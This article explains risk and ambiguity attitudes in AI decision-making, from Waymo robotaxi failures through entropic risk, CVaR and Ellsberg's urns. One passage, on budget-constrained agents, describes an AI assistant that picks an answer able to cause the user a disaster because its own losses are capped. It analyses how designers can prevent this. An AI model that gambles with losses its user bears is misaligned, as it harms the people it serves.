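# Uncertainty-Seeking and Uncertainty-Averse Behaviour in AI Systems, and Why Robustness Depends on Both

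## Known odds, unknown odds and two ways to fail

An uncertainty-averse decision-maker will accept a somewhat worse result on average to know what it will get. An uncertainty-seeking one will give up a sure result for an uncertain one that is no better on average. Economists have studied both dispositions in people for more than a century. Both also appear in AI systems, sometimes by design and sometimes as a by-product of training.

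The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, failed in both ways within a few months in 2025. In December a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came in that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them.

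That autumn the same fleet had made the opposite mistake. Cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, traces the fault to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August, the system sometimes classed the car as blocking the bus and moved it off. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

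Freezing means failing to act, or falling back on a preset behaviour such as stopping, when acting would have done less harm. A reckless gamble is an uncertain action whose possible benefit does not justify its possible harm. The power cut is a fair example of freezing. The school-bus episode is less clearly a gamble, because the recall report describes a misjudgement of the scene but no particular willingness to accept danger. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished how confident people are in a judgement from how they feel about acting at that level of confidence. He observed that some people will hardly take chances at all, while others seem to like uncertainty. If a car misjudges the odds, engineers need to improve its perception or prediction, but if it judges them correctly and still drives on, they need to change how it responds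 to them.

### Risk and ambiguity

Uncertainty means not knowing what an action will lead to. Risk is uncertainty with known odds, as with dice or roulette. Ambiguity is uncertainty with unknown odds, or with outcomes that nobody has thought of.

The distinction between known and unknown odds goes back to Knight. For him, the odds are known when someone can work out, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn down but can tell roughly how many in ten thousand will, and can treat the losses as a regular cost. The odds are unknown when a situation is so nearly unique that there are no similar cases to count. A firm launching an unfamiliar product, for example, has to rely on its own judgement.

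Knight's vocabulary was different from the one above. In the opening chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* he kept the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind alone, and "ambiguity" became the usual name for it only later. The wider sense of "uncertainty" is the one that Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, adopted at the AI company DeepMind. Usage still varies a good deal:

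- *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) keeps "ambiguity" for odds that are unknown but could in principle be found out, and "uncertainty" for problems too ill-defined to have a list of outcomes.
- *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the phrase "radical uncertainty" where people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events.
- The risk-management standard ISO 31000, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether that effect is good or bad. A "risk" in a company's safety documents may therefore have no known odds at all.

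### Agents, policies and training

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and then faces the consequences, such as a robotaxi or a program that plays a marble game. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) reviews at length. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. In its basic form, it assumes that these probabilities are known exactly, so it can represent risk but not ambiguity.

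A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Some policies pick a single action in each state, while others assign probabilities to several actions and choose among them at random using those probabilities. A policy can depend on the present state alone or on a remembered history. It can also include a fallback, which is a preset behaviour for when uncertainty is too high, or a deferral, which hands the decision to a human or another system, as Waymo's confirmation check does.

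Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The designer assigns a number, the reward, to what happens, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The usual goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time, often with later ones counting for less, averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probability. The expected return doesn't measure how much returns vary. A policy that gets 10 every time has the same expected return as one that gets 0 or 20 with equal probability, and ordinary training gives no reason to prefer either.

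Robustness means keeping performance acceptable when deployment differs from training, whether the change is in the system's surroundings or in its own software. Badings and colleagues point out that the best policy for one exact set of probabilities is usually very sensitive to small changes in them, and in practice engineers estimate the probabilities from limited data. Deployment can also bring situations that training did not cover, and the policy still produces an action in them. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages and became a problem only when nearly a third of the city lost power. In the school-bus case, the change was in the software. The feature for keeping out of the way of buses was older than the fault, which appeared only after engineers altered how the system predicted other road users' behaviour.

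### Two boxes of ten marbles

Grau-Moya and colleagues explain the difference between risk and ambiguity with a small game. A player sees two transparent boxes, each holding ten coloured marbles, and chooses one. Someone then draws a marble at random from that box, and its colour decides the payoff: +1 for green, 0 for white and −1 for red. Some boxes also contain blue marbles. The player can count these like the others but does not know their payoffs.

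Two definitions help here. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and r(o) is its payoff, then

EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × r(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent values as much as a given gamble. An expected-value maximiser always picks the option with the highest average payoff, so its certainty equivalent for any gamble is that gamble's average payoff.

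| Case | Left box | Right box | Expected values (left, right) | Expected-value maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 3 green, 7 red | 7 green, 3 red | −0.4, +0.4 | Chooses right |
| (b) | A sure 0 | 5 green, 5 red | 0, 0 | Indifferent |
| (c) | Known payoffs averaging 0 | 10 blue, payoffs unknown | 0, undefined | No answer |
| (d) | Known payoffs averaging 0 | 4 known payoffs, 6 unknown | 0, undefined | No answer |

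In case (a), the right box has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4, and the left box has an expected payoff of −0.4. The payoffs are equally spread out in both, so even a cautious player chooses the right box. In case (b), the player chooses between a sure 0 and an even chance of +1 or −1. Both average 0, so an expected-value maximiser has no preference, but a risk-averse agent takes the sure 0.

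In case (c) the calculation cannot start, because r(o) has no value for a blue marble. If each blue marble pays −1, 0 or +1, the right box could be worth anything from −1 to +1 on average. Case (d) is what remains after someone reveals the payoffs of four of the ten marbles and those four cancel out. Six are still unknown, so the average now lies somewhere between −0.6 and +0.6. Every further marble revealed narrows the range, and once all ten are known the player is back to an ordinary risk. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this as learning reducing ambiguity to risk. Until then an expected-value maximiser has a range where it needs a number, and the range has 0 in the middle of it, which is exactly what the other box is worth. (An ambiguity-averse agent does have an answer in both cases, and goes left.)

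The standard solution is to assume a prior, a set of probabilities that the agent adopts before it has evidence. If it assumes that each blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or +1, the right box is worth 0 in both (c) and (d), and the agent is indifferent. If it instead assumes a one-half chance of +1 and a one-quarter chance each of 0 and −1, the right box in case (c) is worth +0.25 and the agent goes right. If the chances of +1 and −1 are swapped, it goes left. The marbles are the same in each calculation, so the choice depends entirely on the assumed prior.

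*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) illustrates the same dependence with a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options whose chances of paying out are unknown. The paper gives its conventional agents priors at the extremes of what the rules of the game allow, and the agents behave differently depending on which extreme they are given. The paper acknowledges that this demonstration is deliberately stark. A designer could have picked a more moderate prior, but that would still be the designer's choice.

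Whether it is reasonable to make up a prior is an old dispute, and Knight supports the sceptics less clearly than his reputation suggests. He held that in a single isolated case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people express their guess as a probability and treat it like any other. Grau-Moya and colleagues accept the objection as fair, but doubt that it is sensible to act with confidence on an invented number. They borrow an example from the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler: if a person is asked whether all Cydophines are Abordites, and has no idea what either word means, is that person really 50% sure, or do they simply not know?

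Software can seldom leave the question open. DeepMind's work started from meta-learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one. Agents trained in the standard way behave as if they held a prior drawn from their training tasks and maximised expected value under it. Grau-Moya and colleagues observe that when these agents face something new, they act as though the odds were known. In case (c), where the table shows that the theory gives "no answer", a trained system would still pick a box, and an onlooker could not tell from the pick alone that the system had no basis for it.

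### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers more often distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, is the randomness of a process itself. In an example from Badings and colleagues, a car accelerated repeatedly with the same force reaches a slightly different speed each time. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, is a lack of information that more data could supply. An engineer may know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, and a better measurement would narrow that range.

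The aleatoric–epistemic distinction differs from the distinction between risk and ambiguity. The first concerns where uncertainty comes from and whether data would reduce it, while the second concerns whether the agent has probabilities to work with. Suppose someone has already drawn a marble from the right box in case (b) and is hiding it in a closed hand. Its colour is now fixed, so the uncertainty is epistemic, but the odds are still even, so the situation is one of risk. Badings and colleagues make the same point about the car, whose uncertain mass could be described with ordinary probabilities if the engineer knew how likely each value was. Case (c) combines ignorance of the payoffs with the randomness of the draw. Grau-Moya and colleagues even place both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty within risk, as two kinds of probability, one belonging to the world and the other to the agent's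 beliefs.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less settled than its wide use implies. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the label depends on the analyst's choice of model. Epistemic uncertainty itself has several incompatible definitions. *Position* (2025), which reviews them with language-model agents in mind, considers a learner that has ruled out all but two explanations, each of which predicts a different outcome with certainty. The learner has a great deal of epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but almost none if it means how many remain. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) offers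 a way to reconcile the various measures by deriving them from different choices of loss, the function that scores a prediction's errors. Either way, a high score on an epistemic-uncertainty measure does not by itself show that the odds are unknown or settle whether the system should stop or go ahead.

### The claim about robustness

Grau-Moya and colleagues start from the view that AI systems should know when to be cautious to avoid catastrophe and when to take risks for a greater benefit. A robust system, they argue, must be able to distinguish what it knows from what it does not, which in their judgement most machine-learning models of 2022 could not do. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated the argument and named critical infrastructure, healthcare and the military as the areas where it matters most.

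The thesis is that a robust system needs both uncertainty-averse and uncertainty-seeking behaviour, and needs to fit each to the situation. The DeepMind experiments test the narrower claim that training can produce both dispositions in marble games and a small grid world. They do not compare the robustness of systems that have both dispositions with that of systems that have only one. The thesis would be wrong if a system with a single fixed attitude, such as always taking the cautious option, performed acceptably across the same range of conditions as a system with both.

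## Attitudes to known odds: risk aversion and risk seeking

In case (b) of the marble game, a risk-averse player prefers the sure 0 to an even chance of +1 or −1, although both options average 0. Economists explain this preference in two ways, which lead to different formulas.

### Curved utility and dislike of spread

The older explanation for risk aversion is that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. Daniel Bernoulli used it in 1738 to explain why people won't pay much for a coin game with infinite average winnings. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) describes how he replaced the average payoff with the average utility, where utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person deciding. If R is the random payoff and u the utility function, the agent maximises E[u(R)], where E is the average over the known odds.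 In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this theory an axiomatic basis.

The agent's attitude to risk then depends on the shape of u. If u is concave, meaning that it flattens out as payoffs rise, losing 1 takes away more utility than winning 1 adds, and the agent turns down the gamble in case (b). A convex u, which gets steeper, makes the agent accept it, and a straight line makes the agent indifferent. In the 1960s Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt gave the standard measure of the bend at a payoff level x:

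A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x).

Here u′ is the slope of the curve and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope makes A independent of the units of utility. A is positive where the agent is risk-averse and negative where it is risk-seeking.

A utility curve can bend more at some levels of wealth than at others, so the same agent can be cautious when poor and close to risk-neutral when rich. Alnazer and colleagues give the example of a quiz-show contestant who doesn't know the answer to the last question. She can leave with $500,000, or guess and get either $1,000,000 or $32,000 with equal probability, which averages $516,000. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth. If she has no savings, the guess is worth about as much to her as a sure $179,000, so she leaves. If she has $10 million in the bank, the guess is worth about $505,000, so she takes it.

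The other explanation is that the agent values payoffs in proportion to their size but dislikes spread itself. Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory, which trades an investment's average return against its variance, works this way. Grau-Moya and colleagues mention both explanations and use the one based on spread for their marble players.

### Four ways to value a gamble

The simplest formula based on spread is the mean-variance rule:

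E[R] + β × Var[R].

Var[R] is the variance, the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean. A negative β gives risk aversion, a positive β gives risk seeking, and β = 0 leaves only the average payoff. In case (b) the variance is 1, so with β = −1 the gamble is worth −1.

Variance counts a surprising gain as heavily as a surprising loss, which can lead to absurd choices. A free lottery ticket that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. An agent using the mean-variance rule with β = −1 would therefore value the ticket at −20 and pay to get rid of it, even though it cannot lose money. No agent with an ordinary utility function, however curved, would do that. The rule also leaves out everything about the distribution beyond its mean and variance, such as whether the spread comes from frequent small losses or a rare disaster.

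The entropic risk measure avoids the lottery-ticket problem:

(1/β) × log E[exp(βR)].

At β = −1, the entropic measure values the ticket at +0.69 and the gamble in case (b) at −0.43. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) shows that this measure is the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility function and that it approaches the plain average as β goes to 0. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) adds that exponential utility is the only kind, apart from changes of scale and starting point, whose Arrow–Pratt measure is a positive constant, which is −β in the notation used here. The entropic measure therefore fits both explanations of risk aversion, because it comes from a curved utility function and responds to the variance and every finer feature of the spread.

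The drawback of its constant bend is that an agent using it treats a given gamble the same way whether it is rich or nearly ruined, so it could not reproduce the contestant's change of mind. The agent is also sensitive to the size of the stakes. If the marbles in case (b) pay +10 and −10, the value at β = −1 is −9.31, so the agent marks the gamble down by 93% of the stake, up from 43%.

A third formula averages the payoffs after reweighting each outcome's probability by exp(βR):

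E[R × exp(βR)] / E[exp(βR)].

With a negative β, this makes bad outcomes count as more likely than they are. Grau-Moya and colleagues build their risk-sensitive training on this reweighting, and in case (b) it gives −0.76 at β = −1. The differences between the three formulas depend on how far β is from 0:

| Value of case (b) | β = −0.1 | β = −1 | β = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | −0.10 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
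| Entropic | −0.05 | −0.43 | −0.77 |
| Reweighted average | −0.10 | −0.76 | −0.995 |

For small β, the reweighted average is close to the mean plus β times the variance. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove this in general, and it is why the first and third rows agree at β = −0.1. The entropic measure is close to the mean plus half of β times the variance. It equals the average of the reweighted values for every β between 0 and the chosen one, so it always stays closer to the mean. The approximation fails when β is further from 0. Reweighting can at most make the red marble certain, so the reweighted average never drops below −1, while the mean-variance rule keeps falling in a straight line and at β = −3 values the gamble below its worst outcome. Two systems with the same β may therefore differ considerably in how cautious they are.

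Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes a different approach and averages only the worst outcomes. The designer picks a fraction α, such as the worst tenth. If the payoffs vary continuously,

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ VaR_α(R)],

where VaR_α(R), the value at risk, is the payoff that marks the upper edge of the worst α fraction. With a few discrete outcomes, an outcome that straddles the edge counts only in part. In case (b), CVaR is −1 for the worst half and −0.25 for the worst 80%. With α = 1 it is the plain average.

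CVaR leaves out everything above the cut-off. A box with one red and nine white marbles averages −0.1, and a box with one red and nine green averages +0.8, yet both have a CVaR of −1 for the worst tenth. An agent that relied on CVaR alone would have no reason to prefer the second box.

### Risk aversion as planning against an opponent

Risk-averse valuations matter for robustness because they are mathematically equivalent to planning for worse odds than the agent believes it faces.

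Suppose the agent believes in odds P, and an imaginary opponent can replace them with other odds Q before the draw. The opponent wants the agent to do badly, but changing the odds has a price. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(o) × log(Q(o) / P(o)),

which is 0 when the odds are unchanged and grows as Q moves away from P. For a negative β, the entropic measure is exactly what the agent is left with after the opponent's best move:

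(1/β) log E_P[exp(βR)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + D(Q‖P)/|β| }.

This follows from a result known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *InFlow* (2026) applies to planning seasonal energy storage. Case (b) at β = −1 shows how it works. The opponent can raise the chance of a red marble from one half to anything up to certainty:

| Chance of red | Average payoff | Price to the opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
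| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.40 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| 88% | −0.76 | 0.33 | −0.43 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 0.69 | −0.31 |

The opponent stops at 88%, because any further shift would add more to the penalty than it took from the player's average payoff. Those odds are the original ones reweighted by exp(βR), so the average payoff under them is the reweighted average of −0.76. Adding the penalty of 0.33 gives the entropic value of −0.43.

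The equation also guarantees a minimum average payoff. If the true odds are Q, the agent's average payoff will be at least its entropic value minus D(Q‖P)/|β|. In case (b), if 70% of draws are really red, the minimum is −0.43 − 0.08 = −0.51 (−0.516 before rounding), and the true average is −0.40. A designer may find it easier to limit how far the odds can move than to set a penalty for moving them. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) connects the entropic measure to the worst average cost within such a limit.

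With a positive β the opponent becomes a helper, who shifts the odds in the agent's favour and whose price comes off the result:

(1/β) log E_P[exp(βR)] = max over Q of { E_Q[R] − D(Q‖P)/β }.

At β = +1 the helper makes green 88% likely, and the agent values the gamble at +0.43. If the odds change, this equation guarantees that the agent's average payoff will be *at most* its entropic value plus D(Q‖P)/β, but it gives no lower bound. So if risk seeking contributes to robustness, it must be for some reason other than this duality.

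### When the opponent has a budget

CVaR can also be described using an opponent that changes the probabilities, but this opponent faces a fixed limit instead of a penalty. It can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. With α = 0.5, it can double the probability of red in case (b) from one half to 1, which gives a CVaR of −1.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this to a sequence of decisions. Their opponent may change the odds at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any path cannot exceed 1/α. They prove that the CVaR of the total cost equals the expected cost under the worst changes within that limit. If α is 0.05, the limit is 20. The opponent could then make a one-in-twenty gust of wind certain at the first step, but it could not worsen the odds later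 on that path. Chow and colleagues contrast this with older robust methods, which in effect let the worst happen at every step and so produce very conservative plans.

Chow and colleagues also simulated a vehicle crossing a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move had a cost of 1 and a 5% chance of slipping to a random neighbouring cell, and hitting an obstacle had a cost of 40 and ended the mission. A risk-neutral policy minimised expected cost, and a risk-averse policy minimised the average of the worst 11% of costs. Both used the same map. They then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability one half and ran each policy 400 times. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the risk-averse policy's average cost was only about 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1).

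The theorem does not strictly cover this test, because it lets the opponent make slips more frequent, whereas the test put obstacles in cells that the map had marked as free. The cautious policy probably did well because it keeps clear of obstacles in case of a slip, which also helps when the obstacles have moved. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the same precaution working against both dangers, and it comes from a single layout.

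The paper's planning algorithm turned out to have a flaw. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a small problem in which the algorithm chooses an action that it values at 100 but whose true CVaR is 0. The equivalence between CVaR and the opponent's budget still holds, as do the failure counts, which came from direct simulation. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) show a problem in which no single policy of this type is optimal at every starting level of risk. They recommend training a separate policy for each desired level. An operator therefore could not rely on one trained system to adjust its caution correctly when they change the risk level.

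Part of the difficulty is that CVaR is not consistent over time, as *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) explains in work on route planning for planetary rovers. Suppose a rover plans for the worst tenth of whole missions, and the first half of the mission goes very well. Every outcome still possible may now lie outside that worst tenth, so the original plan gives the rover no reason to be careful. If it made a new plan at that point, again for the worst tenth of outcomes, it would be careful. The entropic measure does not have this problem. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), it is essentially the only measure besides the average that depends only on the distribution of payoffs and gives the same answer whether a plan is evaluated in stages or all at once.

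### What the protection leaves out

The entropic measure and CVaR both protect against errors in the odds of outcomes that the agent's model already contains, such as when a road is more slippery than the data suggested. Neither protects against an outcome to which the model gives zero probability, however cautious the agent is. CVaR's opponent multiplies the model's probabilities, and Godbout and Durand note that this affects only events whose probability is not already zero. For the entropic measure, *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states that moving any probability onto an outcome that the model rules out incurs an infinite penalty.

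The opponent also can't change the payoffs, only the odds. If the designer has set the penalty for a collision at 40 when it should be 4,000, planning against altered odds will not correct it.

Risk aversion can contribute to freezing. In case (b), the opponent cannot change the left box because the model gives it a single outcome. A risk-averse agent therefore favours whatever its model treats as certain. If a robotaxi's model lists waiting as a sure 0 and crossing as a gamble, greater risk aversion makes the car wait more often, even when waiting blocks an ambulance. The duality does not protect against this error, because the error is in the option that looks safe. Handling doubts about the model itself requires a different kind of rule, such as judging each option by whichever of several models gives it the worst result.

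### Budgets and deadlines

A designer can build an attitude to risk into an agent's valuation, but one can also arise in an agent that only maximises expected reward, if the agent has to stop when it runs out of resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more. Any loss beyond the remaining budget falls on someone else, so a reward of r counts for the agent as max(−b, r), where b is the budget.

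In the paper's coin game, the better choice depends on how much money the agent has and how many rounds are left. In each round the agent can take a sure $1 or flip a coin for +$10 or −$10. The flip averages 0, so the sure dollar is normally better. But an agent with only $1 can lose only $1, so with one round left the flip averages +$4.50 and the agent should flip. With $1 and three rounds left, flipping first is still slightly better, with an average final sum of $6.88 against $6.50. With $1 and ten rounds left, taking the sure dollar every time yields $11, while flipping first yields $10 on average even with the best play afterwards, because half the time the agent goes broke and misses the remaining nine rounds of earnings.

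Two effects pull against each other here. The limit on losses encourages gambling, and the prospect of future earnings encourages staying in the game. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove what happens in different conditions:

- With a large enough budget, the agent is risk-neutral and picks the action with the highest expected reward. A budget that could absorb the largest possible loss in every remaining round is always enough.
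- With a small budget and a long time left, the agent picks the action most likely to keep it going, even at some cost in reward. A sufficient condition is that the safest action improves the chance of surviving the next step by at least (g + V_max − V_min) / V_max. Here g is the immediate reward that the safe action gives up, and V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest values of continuing for an agent still in the game.
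- With a small budget close to the deadline, the agent picks the action with the best upside and disregards how bad the downside is.

In the condition for caution, V_max grows as the horizon lengthens. If a poor agent can recover within a few steps, the gap between V_max and V_min grows more slowly than V_max, so over a long enough horizon even a small gain in safety decides the choice. The paper's summary loosely attributes caution to long horizons and large budgets together, but under its theorems the agent is cautious when its budget is small and it has plenty of time left. A large budget by itself makes the agent risk-neutral.

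These results rest on the strong assumptions that there is a single resource in discrete amounts and that the agent knows all the odds and rewards and plans perfectly. The budget and the reward are also the same quantity, which suits a trading agent better than one with an allowance of computing time that runs down whether or not it succeeds. A learning agent with an imperfect model might behave differently. However, three reasoning models from early 2025 chose the coins as the theory predicts when told to think at length, in a small illustration that the paper does not offer as statistical evidence.

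The practical difficulty for a designer is that the person the agent works for may bear losses that the agent does not. The paper's example is an AI assistant whose user has limited patience. A moderately detailed answer satisfies the user (+10) 90% of the time and annoys them (−20) otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time but is otherwise a disaster (−100), for an average of 4.5. Asking for more detail always gives +1. If the user has 10 units of patience left and one turn remains, both bad outcomes count as −10 for the assistant. The very detailed answer now averages 9 and the moderately detailed one averages 8, so the assistant chooses the only action that can lead to the disaster.

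Raising the penalty for the disaster from 100 to 1,000 does not change the assistant's choice, because its losses are still capped at 10. A bonus for a different outcome can change it. The assistant would ask for more detail if the neutral result of asking earned an extra reward of more than 8. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer can always steer the agent away from a bad outcome if some other action shares no outcomes with the action that causes it. This guarantee would not apply if the assistant could not ask for more detail, since the moderate and very detailed answers can both lead to a satisfied user.

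If the designer can change the objective, a more direct remedy is to make the agent count the whole loss. The assistant would then choose the moderate answer, which averages 7. Lengthening the agent's planning horizon also helps, but the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of continuing divided by the difference in survival chances. When the safe action is only slightly safer, the horizon may have to be much longer than the task.

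## Attitudes to unknown odds: ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking

The measures of risk aversion described so far all start from a list of odds. Even the imaginary opponent starts with the agent's own list and makes the odds worse. When nobody can supply a list, as with the blue marbles, the agent needs another way to be cautious.

### Ellsberg's two urns

The best-known evidence that people treat unknown odds differently from known odds is a thought experiment in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the second holds them in an unknown proportion. The player picks an urn and wins $100 if a ball drawn from it is red. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the urn with known contents, and most of them still preferred it when he made black the winning colour.

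No single prior fits both choices. Let p be the player's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. If the player prefers the known urn when red wins, p is below one half. If the player also prefers it when black wins, 1 − p is below one half, so p is above one half. Curved utility can't explain the choices either, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so the player should pick the urn with the better chance of winning whatever the curve's shape.

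Grau-Moya and colleagues apply the argument to their marbles. A player who assumes that most blue marbles pay −1 will avoid them, which looks like ambiguity aversion. But if someone swaps the payoffs of +1 and −1, the same assumption makes the blue marbles attractive, and the player should switch boxes. An ambiguity-averse player stays with the known box both times.

A minority of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the unknown urn for both colours. No single prior is consistent with these ambiguity-seeking choices either. Ellsberg considered both patterns deliberate and orderly, and he thought the minority no less reasonable than the majority. The statistician Leonard Savage was among those who persisted in choices that his own axioms of rational choice rule out.

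### Rules for choosing without odds

The simplest rule that produces the majority's choices is maxmin. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world, works out an option's expected value under each, and judges the option by the lowest. If C is the set of models and EV_m(a) is the expected value of action a under model m, the agent picks the action with the highest

min over m in C of EV_m(a).

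The lowest possible chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is 0, and the same is true of black, so a maxmin player prefers the known urn for a bet on either colour. In cases (c) and (d) of the marble game, the right box is worth −1 and −0.6 at worst, so a maxmin player chooses the left box, which is worth 0. Revealing a marble raises the worst-case value unless that marble pays −1, because the worst case already counts every hidden marble as −1. Once all ten marbles are known, maxmin is the same as maximising expected value.

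Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989) proved in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that anyone whose preferences meet five axioms chooses as if they had a set of priors and valued each option by its lowest expected utility across that set. Under one axiom, which concerns hedging, a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either. In the unknown urn, a bet on red and a bet on black are each worth 0 to a maxmin player. But if a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever the urn contains. The coin removes the ambiguity and leaves an ordinary risk worth $50 on average. A maxmin agent may therefore do better by choosing at random. Randomising does not help in the marble game, because a player cannot bet against the blue marbles.

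Maxmin has no room for optimism. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that an agent should mix the best and worst cases:

w × (highest expected value) + (1 − w) × (lowest expected value).

The weight w runs from 0, which gives maxmin, to 1, which gives pure optimism. In case (c) the right box is worth 2w − 1, so the player goes right if w is above one half and left if it is below.

Hurwicz's rule uses only the best and worst cases, even if the agent has good reason to think them unlikely. Ellsberg's own rule combines the worst case with a best estimate, weighted by the agent's confidence in that estimate. In his doctoral thesis, he replaced the worst case with Hurwicz's mixture of the best and worst cases, so that the rule could also describe people who prefer the unknown urn.

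The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses every model in the set. The agent gives each model m a weight μ(m), passes the model's expected value through a curve φ, and averages the results:

Σ μ(m) × φ(EV_m(a)), summed over all models m.

The curve works like a utility function, but it applies to whole models instead of single outcomes. The agent is ambiguity-averse if the curve flattens as values rise, and ambiguity-seeking if it steepens. If the curve is straight, the agent in effect has a single prior.

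The table below compares the rules for a player who is neutral towards known odds. In the smooth rows, the player weights the best and worst possible boxes equally, the curves are −exp(−x) and exp(x), and the values are converted back into marble payoffs.

| Rule | Right box in (b) | Right box in (c) | Right box in (d) | Choice in (c) and (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single even prior | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
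| Maxmin | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | Left |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | Left |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.75 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Right |
| Smooth, cautious | 0 | −0.43 | −0.17 | Left |
| Smooth, bold | 0 | +0.43 | +0.17 | Right |

All six players are indifferent in case (b), where the odds are known, so their attitude to ambiguity is separate from their attitude to risk. The entropic risk measure also gave −0.43 for case (b) at β = −1. The calculation is the same, but the smooth model applies it only to uncertainty about which box is on the table, not to the draw itself.

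The smooth model's weakness is that the agent has to assign weights to the candidate models. If it had no basis for a prior over marbles, it may have no better basis for a prior over boxes. Maxmin doesn't need weights, but somebody still has to decide which models belong in the set.

### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if they had a single prior and maximised expected utility. Bayesians take this as a standard for rational agents and conclude that such agents should always form a prior. Ellsberg's players break the sure-thing principle, the axiom that if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them.

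Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, an early version of an article published the next year, set out what breaking the principle can lead to. They use one urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black. The other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A maxmin player values four bets as follows:

| Bet pays 10 if the ball is | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
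| Black | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 |

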